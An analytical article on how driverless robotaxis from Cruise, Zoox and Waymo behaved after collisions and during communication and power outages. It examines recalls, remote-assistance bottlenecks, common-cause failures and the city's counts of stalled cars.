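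It is less clear why the car initially stayed at the green light. Cruise said it had yielded to the police car, but according to Crowe, the police car began flashing its lights only when it set off after the robotaxi. He wondered whether the software had detected a person approaching and kept the car still as a precaution. If so, the car behaved correctly at first without identifying the traffic stop, and staff had to do that.

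Cruise blamed the unlit headlights on human error and said it had fixed the problem. Its robotaxis could operate only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at the time, so they needed headlights on every trip. The car's fault monitoring evidently did not keep it off the road when its headlights were off.

The police stop is therefore a poor comparison for the 2023 dragging. The staff waited until nobody was beside the car before moving it, and that check would have mattered most in the dragging. If they made a mistake, it was moving the car without telling the officer.

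### The scooter rider beside the Zoox car

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had a much more dangerous incident on the evening of 8 May 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10711* (2025) reproduces the crash report Zoox sent to federal regulators. An empty Zoox car was slowing for a right turn while an electric scooter traveled in the same direction in the curb lane. The car braked to a stop as the scooter began to enter the intersection. The rider hit the right rear side of the stopped car and fell next to it.

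The car then started moving, completed its right turn and stopped a short distance down the side street. The rider walked to the sidewalk and told a Zoox employee about a chipped tooth and jaw pain. The rider declined medical attention and rode away, and nobody called the police.

It was probably at least partly luck that the car did not touch the rider again, since the car turned toward the side the scooter had hit.

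Claims Journal (2025) reported that the scooter hit the car while the car was turning at low speed and that the car "continued turning", but Zoox's crash report gives the car's speed as zero. The difference matters because a stationary car stays where it is unless its software starts it moving. Zoox's software therefore had a natural point at which to check for people nearby, but it still moved the car.

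Zoox explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). The fault affected vehicles that were stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 meters per second (about 1.1 mph). If a person was lying at certain spots next to such a vehicle, it might in rare cases drive on "without continuing to detect" them. The word "continuing" suggests that the software detected the person and then lost track of them. That fits the events of 8 May, when the car had tracked the rider and braked to yield moments before the fall.

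Zoox did not explain in the filing why low speed made the tracking worse. One possible reason is that a moving car sees whatever is beside it from changing angles, while a stationary one keeps the same blind spots. The fault is a particular problem at low speed because people are most likely to be right next to a car when it is standing still.

Zoox gave two reasons in the filing why the risk did not arise at higher speeds. Losing track of someone was "highly unlikely" while the vehicle was in motion, and if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert Zoox's remote "teleguidance" team. But a collision had also put the rider there on 8 May, and the car still moved. Perhaps the impact detector missed a light bump that left no damage on the car, or perhaps it worked and the car set off before anyone had looked at the alert. Zoox did not say which.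 An alert keeps a car in place only if the car is also programmed to wait for a reply, and Cruise's car in 2023 had not waited either.

Unlike Cruise's car, the Zoox car was not carrying out a fallback maneuver when it moved off. According to Zoox's account, it had stopped to yield and then resumed its planned turn. It needed a fallback rule to keep it stopped after the impact, but either it had no such rule or nothing triggered it.

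### The recall and the new rule

Zoox paused all its driverless operations after the crash. By 15 May it had found the cause and tested new software. It installed the update across the fleet on 21 May and filed a recall the next day. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including robotaxis and converted test vehicles with drivers. It was the company's second software recall that month, according to Claims Journal.

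In the filing, Zoox describes the remedy only as a software update "to address the issue identified above". In its public statement, quoted in TechCrunch's *Zoox issues second robotaxi software recall in a month following collision*, Zoox says the update would make the software better at tracking people and would "further prevent vehicle movement" if someone on foot or on a scooter, for example, "may be very near". The better tracking is meant to correct the software's information about nearby people, and the restriction on movement changes what the car does with that information. The word "further" suggests that the car already had a weaker restriction of this kind.

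The words "may be" are the most useful in the statement because the software had lost track of the rider on 8 May. A rule that holds the car only when its sensors currently detect a person would not have helped, but one that also holds it when someone *may* be there can work even after the track is lost. The obvious way to build this is to store the person's last detected position and treat it as occupied until the sensors show the person leaving or the spot empty. Zoox has not said whether its rule works this way, how close "very near" is, or who can release a car that is holding still.

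Koopman's proposed ban is instead triggered by a collision. If someone may have been injured, the car stays put until a human approves the movement. This could protect someone whom the car hit without ever having tracked them, while Zoox's rule could protect someone who falls beside a parked robotaxi without touching it, which no impact detector would register. A company could use both, and since Zoox's rule depends on tracking and Koopman's on detecting impacts, a single fault would be less likely to make both fail.

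Zoox's rule probably disrupts normal service more. Robotaxis pick up passengers at crowded curbs, where somebody is nearly always within arm's reach of the car. If the rule held the car for all of them, a group chatting outside a bar could keep it there for as long as they stood nearby. A practical rule has to treat a person who is lying down or has suddenly vanished from view differently from one standing on the sidewalk. That brings back some of the dependence on perception that the rule was supposed to reduce.

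### Santa Monica: a remote worker moves the car

A driverless car behaved better after a collision in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles near an elementary school. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that the girl stood up immediately and walked to the sidewalk. The car "remained stopped, moved to the side of the road, and stayed there" until police allowed it to leave.

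Waymo's post leaves out who decided that the car should move. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, addressed this in March in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the report, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb a little farther north, where it stayed until the police arrived.

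This is the order of events that Koopman recommends, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the car had to wait. A rule may have kept it stopped until the agent released it, which would make the outcome repeatable. Or the software may have been free to move off by itself and the agent responded before it did, in which case the outcome might depend on how quickly someone in Michigan answered the call.

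NHTSA may be able to find out through the investigation it opened on 28 January, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency said it would look at Waymo's "post-impact response" as well as the car's caution near the school. In later questions, which appear in Waymo's published reply without the answers, it asked when the car requested remote help, how long the link's delay was, and whether the car detected a collision. It also asked for video of the whole crash event, which it defined to include any safety-relevant activity after the contact, such as reaching a stable stop.

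That definition fills a gap in crash reporting. Waymo's initial crash report, which Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026) reproduces, ends at the moment of contact. If Cruise's report on the October 2023 crash had ended there too, it would have omitted the dragging. The NTSB's investigation of the Santa Monica collision was still open in September 2026.

### What a driver would have checked

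The decision about moving the car was easy in Santa Monica because the girl had visibly walked to the sidewalk, in daylight, and so was not under it. The car was also unlikely to have run over her, since a car that brakes hard from 6 mph stops in roughly two feet. She was still hurt, as was the Zoox rider who got up and rode home, so a careful driver would ask about injuries even after the person has stood up. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that first responders examined the girl with a parent present.

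A person on the ground is harder to detect, and a human driver doesn't have a better view than the car. Someone lying beside the rear wheel is usually out of sight from the driver's seat and may not show up in the mirrors either. But the driver remembers a scooter on the right and then a thump, and can no longer see the scooter. Almost anyone would get out and look before completing the turn.

Zoox's software had most of the same evidence. It had yielded to the scooter, so it had detected a rider nearby, and the car had an impact-detection system. Cruise's software in 2023 had likewise tracked a pedestrian, lost her and then registered a collision. Both cars responded to losing track of a person much as if that person had left. A driver would assume the person was still nearby, since someone who disappears right next to a car usually is.

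The October 2023 dragging is hard to dismiss as a freak accident because two companies' cars failed in such a similar way. That exact sequence may never recur, but the Zoox car drove off beside a person on the ground without a second driver, a raised leg or a faulty map being involved. Two events are too few to show how common the problem is, and Zoox calls the circumstances rare. Crash reports may also miss some cases, since Zoox would probably have had no collision to report if the rider had fallen without touching the car.

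A remote worker can do the driver's check instead, which seems to have worked in Santa Monica, but the worker can also get it wrong. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB found that an agent, also in Novi, answered "No". That answer set the car moving again, and it passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Several other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

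A remote worker depends largely on the car's cameras. In June 2026 an empty Zoox car drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a remote worker then guided it as it reversed. Smoke that blocks the cameras also blocks the worker's view, whereas a driver could have opened the door and asked a firefighter whether it was safe to back up.

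## Cruise, 2022 and 2023: groups of cars stalled when links failed

A remote worker needs a working data link to release a waiting car. On at least three nights in 2022 and 2023, Cruise's link to its cars in San Francisco failed or slowed, and groups of cars stalled in traffic.

| Date | Cars affected | Duration | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2022 | Whole fleet out of contact | 20 minutes | None published |
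| 28 June 2022 | Nearly 60 across the city, including 13 to 20 at one intersection | 90 minutes across the city, about two hours at the intersection | Lost contact with a Cruise server |
| 11 August 2023 | About ten in the North Beach district | 15 minutes | At first, a cellular network overloaded by a music festival some four miles away; five days later, a pedestrian who touched one car, with slow data delaying help |

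### What happened on the three nights

WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) describes the two 2022 stalls using internal Cruise documents and messages. On 18 May, the cars were stopped in the street while staff could not locate them, talk to the passengers, or use the remote system that normally got stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson told the magazine that the cars stuck that evening "were able to move over" using their fallback systems. Both accounts may be true, but of different cars.

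On 28 June the cars lost their connection to a Cruise server. Near Golden Gate Park, stopped Cruise cars ahead, beside and behind boxed in one driver, Calvin Hu, along with a paratransit bus. He escaped by driving over the curb of the median. The worst jam was at Gough and Fulton streets, where an eyewitness quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 253* counted as many as 20 cars stopped for about two hours. The City and County of San Francisco (2023), in comments to NHTSA, put the number at 13. The Drive, citing Reddit posts, reported that the cars filled three of the four lanes and that the first of six or seven Cruise employees took about 20 minutes to arrive.

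S&P Global's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* notes that staff recovered the cars partly by remote assistance and partly by hand. So some cars probably stayed stuck after the link came back for others. In May, a Cruise employee had written anonymously to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity", and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover them.

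The August 2023 stall came one day after the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid service. At about 11 p.m. on a Friday, as many as ten Cruise cars blocked two narrow streets of bars and restaurants, trapping human drivers among them. The Cruise cars flashed their lights for 15 minutes and then drove on, according to witnesses in the Los Angeles Times article *San Francisco’s North Beach streets clogged as long line of Cruise robotaxis* (2023). Aaron Peskin, who represented the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, texted a Cruise manager at 11:01 p.m. to ask what was happening. She replied the next morning that the Outside Lands festival had affected cellular service and the "ability for RA [remote assistance] advisors to route cars".

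### Whether the lost link stopped the cars or kept them stopped

The press tends to report that the cars lost their connection and stopped, which could describe two different mechanisms. The lost connection alone may have made a car stop. Or the car may have stopped for another reason, such as a crowd or a row of traffic cones, and then stayed there waiting for an answer that staff could not send.

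The two problems need different fixes. If losing the link triggers the stop, engineers can let the car finish its trip, or at least drive to the curb, without a connection. That would not help a car that is already waiting for advice. Engineers would have to make such a car need advice less often or give it something safe to do when no answer comes.

There is some evidence that losing the link could itself stop a car. In KTVU's *Robotaxis under fire for stopping dead in San Francisco*, Koopman says that, according to the companies, cars that lose connectivity stop "to assure safety". The May 2022 outage also fits this explanation better than the idea that cars stopped only when they needed remote advice. Suppose, for illustration, that each car needed advice once an hour on average, at random times. In a 20-minute outage, only about 28% of the fleet would have gotten stuck, and the rest would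 have kept driving. WIRED's account doesn't mention any cars that kept driving, though it also doesn't explicitly say that every car stopped. Over the 90 minutes of the June outage, the same assumption gives about 78%, so either explanation could account for a stall on that scale.

The evidence favors the explanation that staff could not release stopped cars in August 2023. Cruise texted Peskin that its advisors could not route cars, and did not mention cars stopping because they were offline. Police told the press much the same, according to San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023), and Peskin said that Cruise was considering its own cell network.

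Cruise's written answers to NHTSA from March 2023, which the city quotes, suggest that its design contained both mechanisms. In an outage, a car would keep driving by itself up to a "resiliency threshold", which Cruise redacted, unless it needed a call with customer support or remote assistance. This implies that a short outage would strand only the cars that needed help, while an outage past the threshold would stop the others too. The answers concerned the Origin, a planned shuttle without a steering wheel, but it was to run on the same automated driving system as the existing cars. By March 2023, Cruise had also made several changes in response to the June 2022 stall, so the rule may have been stricter in 2022.

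KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports that Cruise changed its explanation five days after the North Beach stall. The company now said that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for a remote advisor. More pedestrians then came into contact with it, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers queued behind it. Limited bandwidth slowed the advisors' replies to several of the cars.

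In the new account, a passerby started the jam, but the failed link still explains why it lasted a quarter of an hour. Peskin told KTVU that however the cars had become disabled, staff could not reach them in time to move them. The city also objected that the cars stood on two different streets, and that the posted video did not make it obvious that one touch had caused both backups.

Reliance on remote advisors can also help explain why the stalled cars bunched together. A person stuck behind a stopped car backs up or squeezes past, as several drivers did in 2022. A robotaxi in the same place may need a remote advisor to approve an unusual path. If so, each arriving car adds another request to an already slow link, even though nothing is wrong with the car.

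Cruise said that bandwidth trouble did cause a separate set of stalls that night, closer to the festival, and that its field crews had to move several of the cars. Fortune relays a report that a police officer drove one car aside but could not take control of the others, and that the street had to close.

### Why the backup failed too

Remote assistance is a backup for the car's automated decisions. In a petition asking NHTSA to exempt the Origin from some vehicle standards, GM (2023) describes it as one of several remote services. Other staff talk to passengers, monitor the vehicles' condition, and send crews to retrieve those that cannot continue. In an extreme case, the remote team can halt the entire fleet.

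Almost all of these services use the same connection. When it failed in May 2022, Cruise lost the advisors, the passenger line and the map of its cars' locations at once. Losing the map also makes manual recovery harder, because crews have to know where to go. A command to halt the fleet can't get through either, which is one good reason to program cars to stop when they lose the connection. The law may be another reason, because California requires companies to certify that their driverless cars have a two-way link to a remote employee, and Smith told WIRED that losing it might violate Cruise's permits.

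GM's petition lists two main computers, backup batteries, spare motors for steering and braking, and alternative paths for signals between computers and sensors inside the vehicle. For the outside link, Cruise told NHTSA that the Origin would carry SIM cards from all three major carriers. This helps if one carrier has a fault, but much less if tens of thousands of festival visitors are filling all three networks, and not at all if the server at Cruise's end is down.

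### Common-cause failure

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*: one event disables several things that were supposed to fail separately. A backup is only as good as its independence from what it backs up. **The numbers in the following two examples are illustrative and do not come from Cruise or any carrier.**

Suppose a car can use any of three carriers, each of which is unusable 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose a tenth of each carrier's downtime comes from causes that hit all three, such as huge crowds or power cuts. The car then has no link at least 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. That is about a thousand times as long, although each carrier is as reliable as before.

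The same arithmetic explains mass stalls. Take a fleet of 100 cars and compare two ways of losing the link.

| | Each car has its own fault | All cars share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Each car's modem fails on 1 night in 100 | One server fails on 1 night in 100 |
| Average number of cars stalled per night | 1 | 1 |
| Nights with ten or more cars stalled | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

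Each car has the same record in both columns, so a company that tracks only stalls per car or per mile could not tell the columns apart. It would need many more recovery workers if the cars stalled together, because a crew that can handle about one stalled car a night cannot handle a hundred at once. At Gough and Fulton, six or seven employees were evidently too few to clear 13 to 20 cars from the street quickly.

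Both examples assume that cars need help equally often whether or not the link works, which was also untrue at the festival. Cruise said that the crowds around Golden Gate Park made it harder for its cars to maneuver, and that remote staff could normally have moved them sooner. So the crowd increased requests for help while its phones used up the bandwidth needed to answer them. An earthquake or a blackout could do the same on a larger scale. The city asked NHTSA to investigate how the cars would cope with failures of power, traffic signals and cellular networks. In December 2025 stopped Waymo cars blocked San Francisco intersections during a power cut, as Fortune (2025) reported, and in March 2026 more than 100 Baidu cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

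### What San Francisco counted

In September 2022 the city reported 48 incidents with driverless Cruise cars to NHTSA, 28 of them from 911 calls and 20 from social media. Its comments at the time focused on cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for no apparent reason. By 16 August 2023 it had processed reports of 431 incidents. Some involved bad driving, such as failing to yield, but the large majority involved an unexpected stop in an inappropriate place.

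The increase is weak evidence that the cars were getting worse, because Cruise was expanding and people report more incidents once a subject is in the news. But the city believes its count is too low because the employees who see the most incidents, such as crossing guards and parking officers, rarely have time to report them.

Where the city knew the location, over a quarter of the incidents happened in intersections or crosswalks. More than 60% were on the 12% of street miles that account for 68% of the city's severe and fatal injuries, so most of the stops were not on quiet residential streets. This does not show that robotaxis are especially likely to stop on busy streets, since they presumably drive there more often.

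The city listed other incidents since September 2022 that involved more than one Cruise car. Its text gives a total of 21, but the table beside it adds up to 28. Most involved two cars. On 16 May 2023, three cars blocked the way in and out of a fire station. In March 2023, Cruise told NHTSA that it had seen no clustering on a similar scale since June 2022. This was consistent with the city's table, in which the largest group at the time was six cars. Groups of eight or more followed on 11 and 12 May.

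Cruise's own figures cover only cars that a crew had to collect. The company reported 177 unexpected retrievals between 1 January and 18 July 2023, nearly one a day, with an average retrieval time of 14 minutes. The city did not know when Cruise began measuring that time. If Cruise measured only from when staff decided to send a crew, streets were blocked for longer than 14 minutes on average.

These figures exclude cars that eventually drove away by themselves, probably including the North Beach cars. NHTSA asked for records of all stops in a minimal risk condition during 2022. Cruise replied that it did not keep data for long on stops that needed no retrieval, and it supplied about six weeks' worth. It also redacted its decision trees for these stops and its rate of retrievals per 1,000 miles. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often a Cruise car stopped in traffic or how often a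 lost link was involved.

### The reply that a stopped car is safe

Cruise did not regard such stops as failures of its safety system. After the 2022 outages, it told WIRED that its cars were programmed to pull over and switch on their hazard lights when they had a technical problem or met conditions they could not handle. The company said it was trying to make these stops less frequent, but that they would remain part of its safety operations. Engadget's *NHTSA opens probe into GM's autonomous driving technology* reports that Cruise also compared a stalled car to one with a flat tire.

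In August 2023 a Cruise car with a television reporter on board stopped diagonally across two lanes of 19th Avenue for 20 minutes. The company said that the car had encountered an unexpected construction zone and that a "safe stop" was better than continuing. The city pointed out that the avenue carries over 100,000 vehicles a day and that the construction had begun in late 2020.

The crash record partly supports Cruise, since stopping and staying put did well if collisions are the only measure. NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation partly because immobilized cars could become unexpected obstacles. When the agency closed it in August 2024, it had found no crashes associated with inappropriate stopping, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise autonomous*. It did find ten crashes associated with hard braking, with four injuries.

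The city objected to that measure. It argued that a stop that prevents a minor collision may do more harm to neighbors and emergency crews than the collision would have. In July 2023 a Cruise car entered an active fire scene, and 30 minutes passed before remote staff directed it out. Two days later, firefighters needed 17 minutes to clear another Cruise car that had partly blocked a lane beside a fire engine. The city said a fire can double in size in a minute, so even Cruise's internal target of ten minutes to retrieve a car would be far too slow. These incidents would not appear in a crash database, and the city did not show that such a delay had hurt anyone.

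A flat tire is also a poor comparison for a mass stall, because tires go flat one car at a time and a firefighter can ask the driver to roll the car out of the way.

### Whether criticism of stalled cars encouraged quick pull-overs

Koopman conjectures that complaints about blocked lanes encouraged the quick pull-over of October 2023. His evidence includes the *Los Angeles Times* article about the North Beach incident. If he is right, the two kinds of failure are connected, because complaints about stalled cars helped cause one to move when it should have stayed still.

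Cruise was under pressure over its stalled cars. NHTSA had been investigating them since December 2022 and had asked the company what it had done to prevent a repeat of the Gough Street incident. In a draft decision quoted by San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, CPUC staff acknowledged that unplanned stops in unsafe places create hazards and block traffic. After North Beach, seven weeks before the dragging, Peskin said the city might fine the companies thousands of dollars for each blockage.

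However, the preference for pulling over predates most of this criticism. According to Fortune (2023), Cruise submitted GM's petition in February 2022, three months before the May outage. The petition describes a car that either pulls over at the nearest safe place or makes a controlled stop in its lane. The Cruise car that drove away from a police officer in April 2022 was also heading for the nearest safe place to stop, although staff had ordered that move. Clearing the lane is an obvious aim for any traffic engineer, so Cruise did not need outside criticism to think of it.

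The conjecture could still be true in a narrower form, in which Cruise later added the pull-over after minor collisions, or shortened the wait before it, because of complaints. The passage in the petition covers faults in the car and unexpected conditions, but not what the car should do after hitting someone. Elsewhere the petition describes the car unlocking its doors and turning on its hazard lights once it has crashed and stopped, but not whether it first moves out of the lane.

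Cruise's revised account of North Beach gives this version some support. If the account is accurate, a car stopped and waited for an advisor in August 2023 after a pedestrian touched it. The city understood Cruise to be saying that the touch triggered a response like the one to a crash. Stopping and waiting is roughly what Koopman recommends, and it contributed to a traffic jam that made national news. But in October, a car that had just hit a pedestrian stopped for only a twentieth of a second before pulling over.

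Cruise may have changed its rule in response to the jam, or an unchanged rule may have put the two contacts in different categories. Either would explain the contrast. The car in North Beach may also have had nowhere to pull over on such a narrow street. Dated versions of Cruise's redacted table of collision responses could show which explanation is correct.

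## Waymo, December 2025: cars waiting for confirmation in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stalled at intersections in the blacked-out areas. The cars could reach remote staff, but they sent more requests for confirmation than the staff could answer in time. Nobody has reported that they lost their data link, as Cruise's cars did in 2022.

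### The rule that made the cars ask

Waymo's software was already designed to handle dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the outage began, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car could also send a request to remote assistance to confirm its choice before it entered the intersection. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the CPUC that the car then waits until an agent has handled its request.

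Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", without giving a year or saying which mistake it wanted to prevent. One obvious possibility is that glare or a parked truck makes a working signal look dead while the cross street has a green light. A car that treated the signal as a four-way stop could then pull out in front of traffic that has no reason to slow down. When a small fleet meets only a few broken signals a day, people can check each one with little effort. Waymo says the checks worked in smaller outages.

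As far as anyone has reported, Waymo's cars read the signals correctly on 20 December, whereas Cruise's software had acted on a false position in October 2023. The Waymo cars stopped and waited for confirmation, a response that suited one car but not several hundred. This response was almost certainly a hand-written rule, since Waymo calls it a protocol that it established. Waymo has not explained why some cars requested confirmation while others drove on. A learned component may have had low confidence in its reading of the signal, or engineers may have set fixed conditions for requesting confirmation.

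### The evening of 20 December

Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that, according to the utility, PG&E, the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with the signals in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or return them to the depot.

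It is unclear why the surge came two hours after the outage had peaked. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city officials that the cars' "cautious approach" to fully dark signals had run into an unusually large blackout that lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun sets just before five in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may have made unlit intersections harder to interpret. Traffic was also getting worse. Waymo has not said whether darkness or traffic made its cars request confirmation more often.

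Koopman told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo explained that it wanted riders to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Koopman also called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software, which somewhat understates the software's role. Waymo did run short of people to answer the cars' requests for confirmation, but the cars stood still because of a rule in their software, and the filing mentions no time limit after which a car would try something else.

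Suspending the service did not clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports to the city of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. An empty car on its way to the depot has to cross the same dark intersections as one with a passenger, and may send the same requests for confirmation.

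### What counts as a stall

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. In its summary, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis and at least 63 manual retrievals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis.

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., or about two per car.

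The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo objects that the total of 1,593 includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting at a congested merge, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. These objections are fair, and they make the total too high as a measure of the confirmation rule's effect. But the total also omits a car that blocks an intersection for 110 seconds and counts one that stands there for an hour only once. The length of the stops would be more informative, but Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

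The rule worked for most crossings. Even if all 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer happened at dark signals, they affected at most about 23% of the 7,000 crossings. These stops were still enough to cause jams, since a single car can block a lane.

After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews retrieved the rest, including some cars that had already parked out of traffic. Waymo told KQED that its roadside teams and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car twice. City records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, and the city believes this is an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency.

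Waymo at first did not disclose the number of stalls, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later but maintained that such data are generally confidential. The city therefore still lacks a detailed record of where the cars stopped, which it would need to count those near a fire station or on a transit line.

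### Ambulances and fire engines

Fire department records identify three emergencies that evening in which a Waymo car got in the way.

| Dispatched | Emergency | Effect of the Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | The substation fire that caused the blackout | Firefighters had to move it so that more units could get through |
| 5:14 p.m. | Ambulance call near Natoma and 7th streets | The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |
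| 5:32 p.m. | Building fire near Grant Avenue | It blocked the street and held up an additional unit |

The city does not say what happened to the patient. At the Grant Avenue fire, another unit had arrived within four minutes, so the blocked street delayed only part of the response.

Waymo's explanation does not fit the first of these incidents, which happened almost three hours before the surge in requests. That car may have stopped for another reason, such as the fire scene. Neither Waymo nor the city has explained it.

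Dispatchers had trouble getting the cars moved. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted the company himself, sending five messages in three hours. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes the one he sent at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire truck near Grant Avenue.

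At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge of requests that had delayed answers to the cars. The blackout was a common-cause failure, like the server fault that stalled Cruise's fleet. It left more cars needing help, slowed the hotline for reporting stuck cars, and caused more emergencies. San Francisco's 911 center received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58% more.

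Seven of the 42 reports concerned stalled Waymo cars that blocked the city's transit vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes.

Waymo had some warning that its hotline could fail. On 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency center, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company that time too.

### When questions come faster than answers

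Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The 70 include the team that deals with emergency responders. That is one agent for every 43 cars. At that ratio, the 829 cars in the blackout area would have had about 19 agents.

A simple queue shows how such a team can go from coping easily to falling far behind. **The team's size, 20 agents, follows from Waymo's ratio; all the other numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose an agent takes one minute on average to look at a dark intersection and answer, so the team can handle 20 requests a minute. Requests arrive at random, and some answers take longer than others.

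| Situation | Requests per minute | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A few broken signals | 2 | None |
| Small outage | 10 | Practically none |
| Large outage, afternoon | 18 | About 17 seconds |
| Large outage, evening | 30 | Keeps growing until many cars are stuck |

In the first three situations, hardly anyone on the street would notice the cars requesting help. In the evening, ten more requests arrive each minute than the agents can answer, so the backlog initially grows by ten cars a minute. The growth slows because waiting cars make no new requests. Suppose there are 600 cars in the area and each makes one request per 20 minutes of driving. The backlog then levels off at 200 cars, each stuck for about ten minutes, while the other 400 drive. Requests have increased by two-thirds since the afternoon, but the wait for an agent is more than 30 times as long.

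Slower answers can overload the team just as more requests can. If traffic makes the scenes harder to judge and an answer takes 90 seconds, the team can handle only about 13 requests a minute, too few even for the afternoon load. Stalled cars add to the traffic, which can slow the answers further.

Waymo's published figures do not fully explain why its staff fell behind. If all 7,000 crossings happened in the six hours before the suspension, and a car asked for help at every one, agents would have received about 19 requests a minute. If each answer took a minute, 20 agents could barely have kept up, but 70 would have had plenty of time left for other cities. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can increase the supply of remote assistance to match demand. It seems that the requests were heavily concentrated after 5 p.m., that answers took much longer than a minute, or that Waymo could not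 move enough agents to San Francisco quickly. The company has not published the numbers needed to tell which, and it may have had a different number of agents in December than in February.

### Cars that block one another

Poor handling of the queue may also explain the delays. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that Waymo lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded capacity. He has seen this weakness elsewhere in the industry, and it can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was speculating, and wrote before Waymo confirmed that a backlog had formed.

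Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and one resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. To clear such a jam, staff may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Suppose three cars are waiting in a line and the front car sent its request last. Agents who answer requests in the order they arrive will first approve the two cars behind it, which cannot move. By the time the front car is approved, the scene may have changed, and the other two may need new approval. An agent who could see the whole line would start with the front car.

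Waymo has not said in what order it answered the cars' requests for confirmation. But at the hearing it said it had since created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which suggests the old arrangement was inadequate.

Waymo also had a tool for clearing a lane but did not use it. Some of its staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph. In February 2026 the company told Senator Ed Markey that nobody had ever done this outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Moving cars this way one at a time would probably have been too slow to clear the whole backlog, but it might have helped the ambulance.

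Smith also sees the jams as support for adding a minimum standard to J3016's minimal risk condition. If a Waymo car pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance, in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably a Level 3 system, with the person in the remote center as the human on standby. A human driver stops at a dead signal for a few seconds and then takes a turn, so Waymo could only partly defend the pauses by replying that every driver has to stop there.

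### Waymo's fix and the earthquake question

Waymo now marks regions that have lost power and sends this information to its cars. This is sensible because a signal that looks dark during a blackout almost certainly has no power, and a person's confirmation adds little. In the queue example, an update that removed two-thirds of the evening requests would bring them down to ten a minute, and the wait would almost disappear. To get the same result by hiring, Waymo would need more than 30 agents on hand for an event that may happen once in several years.

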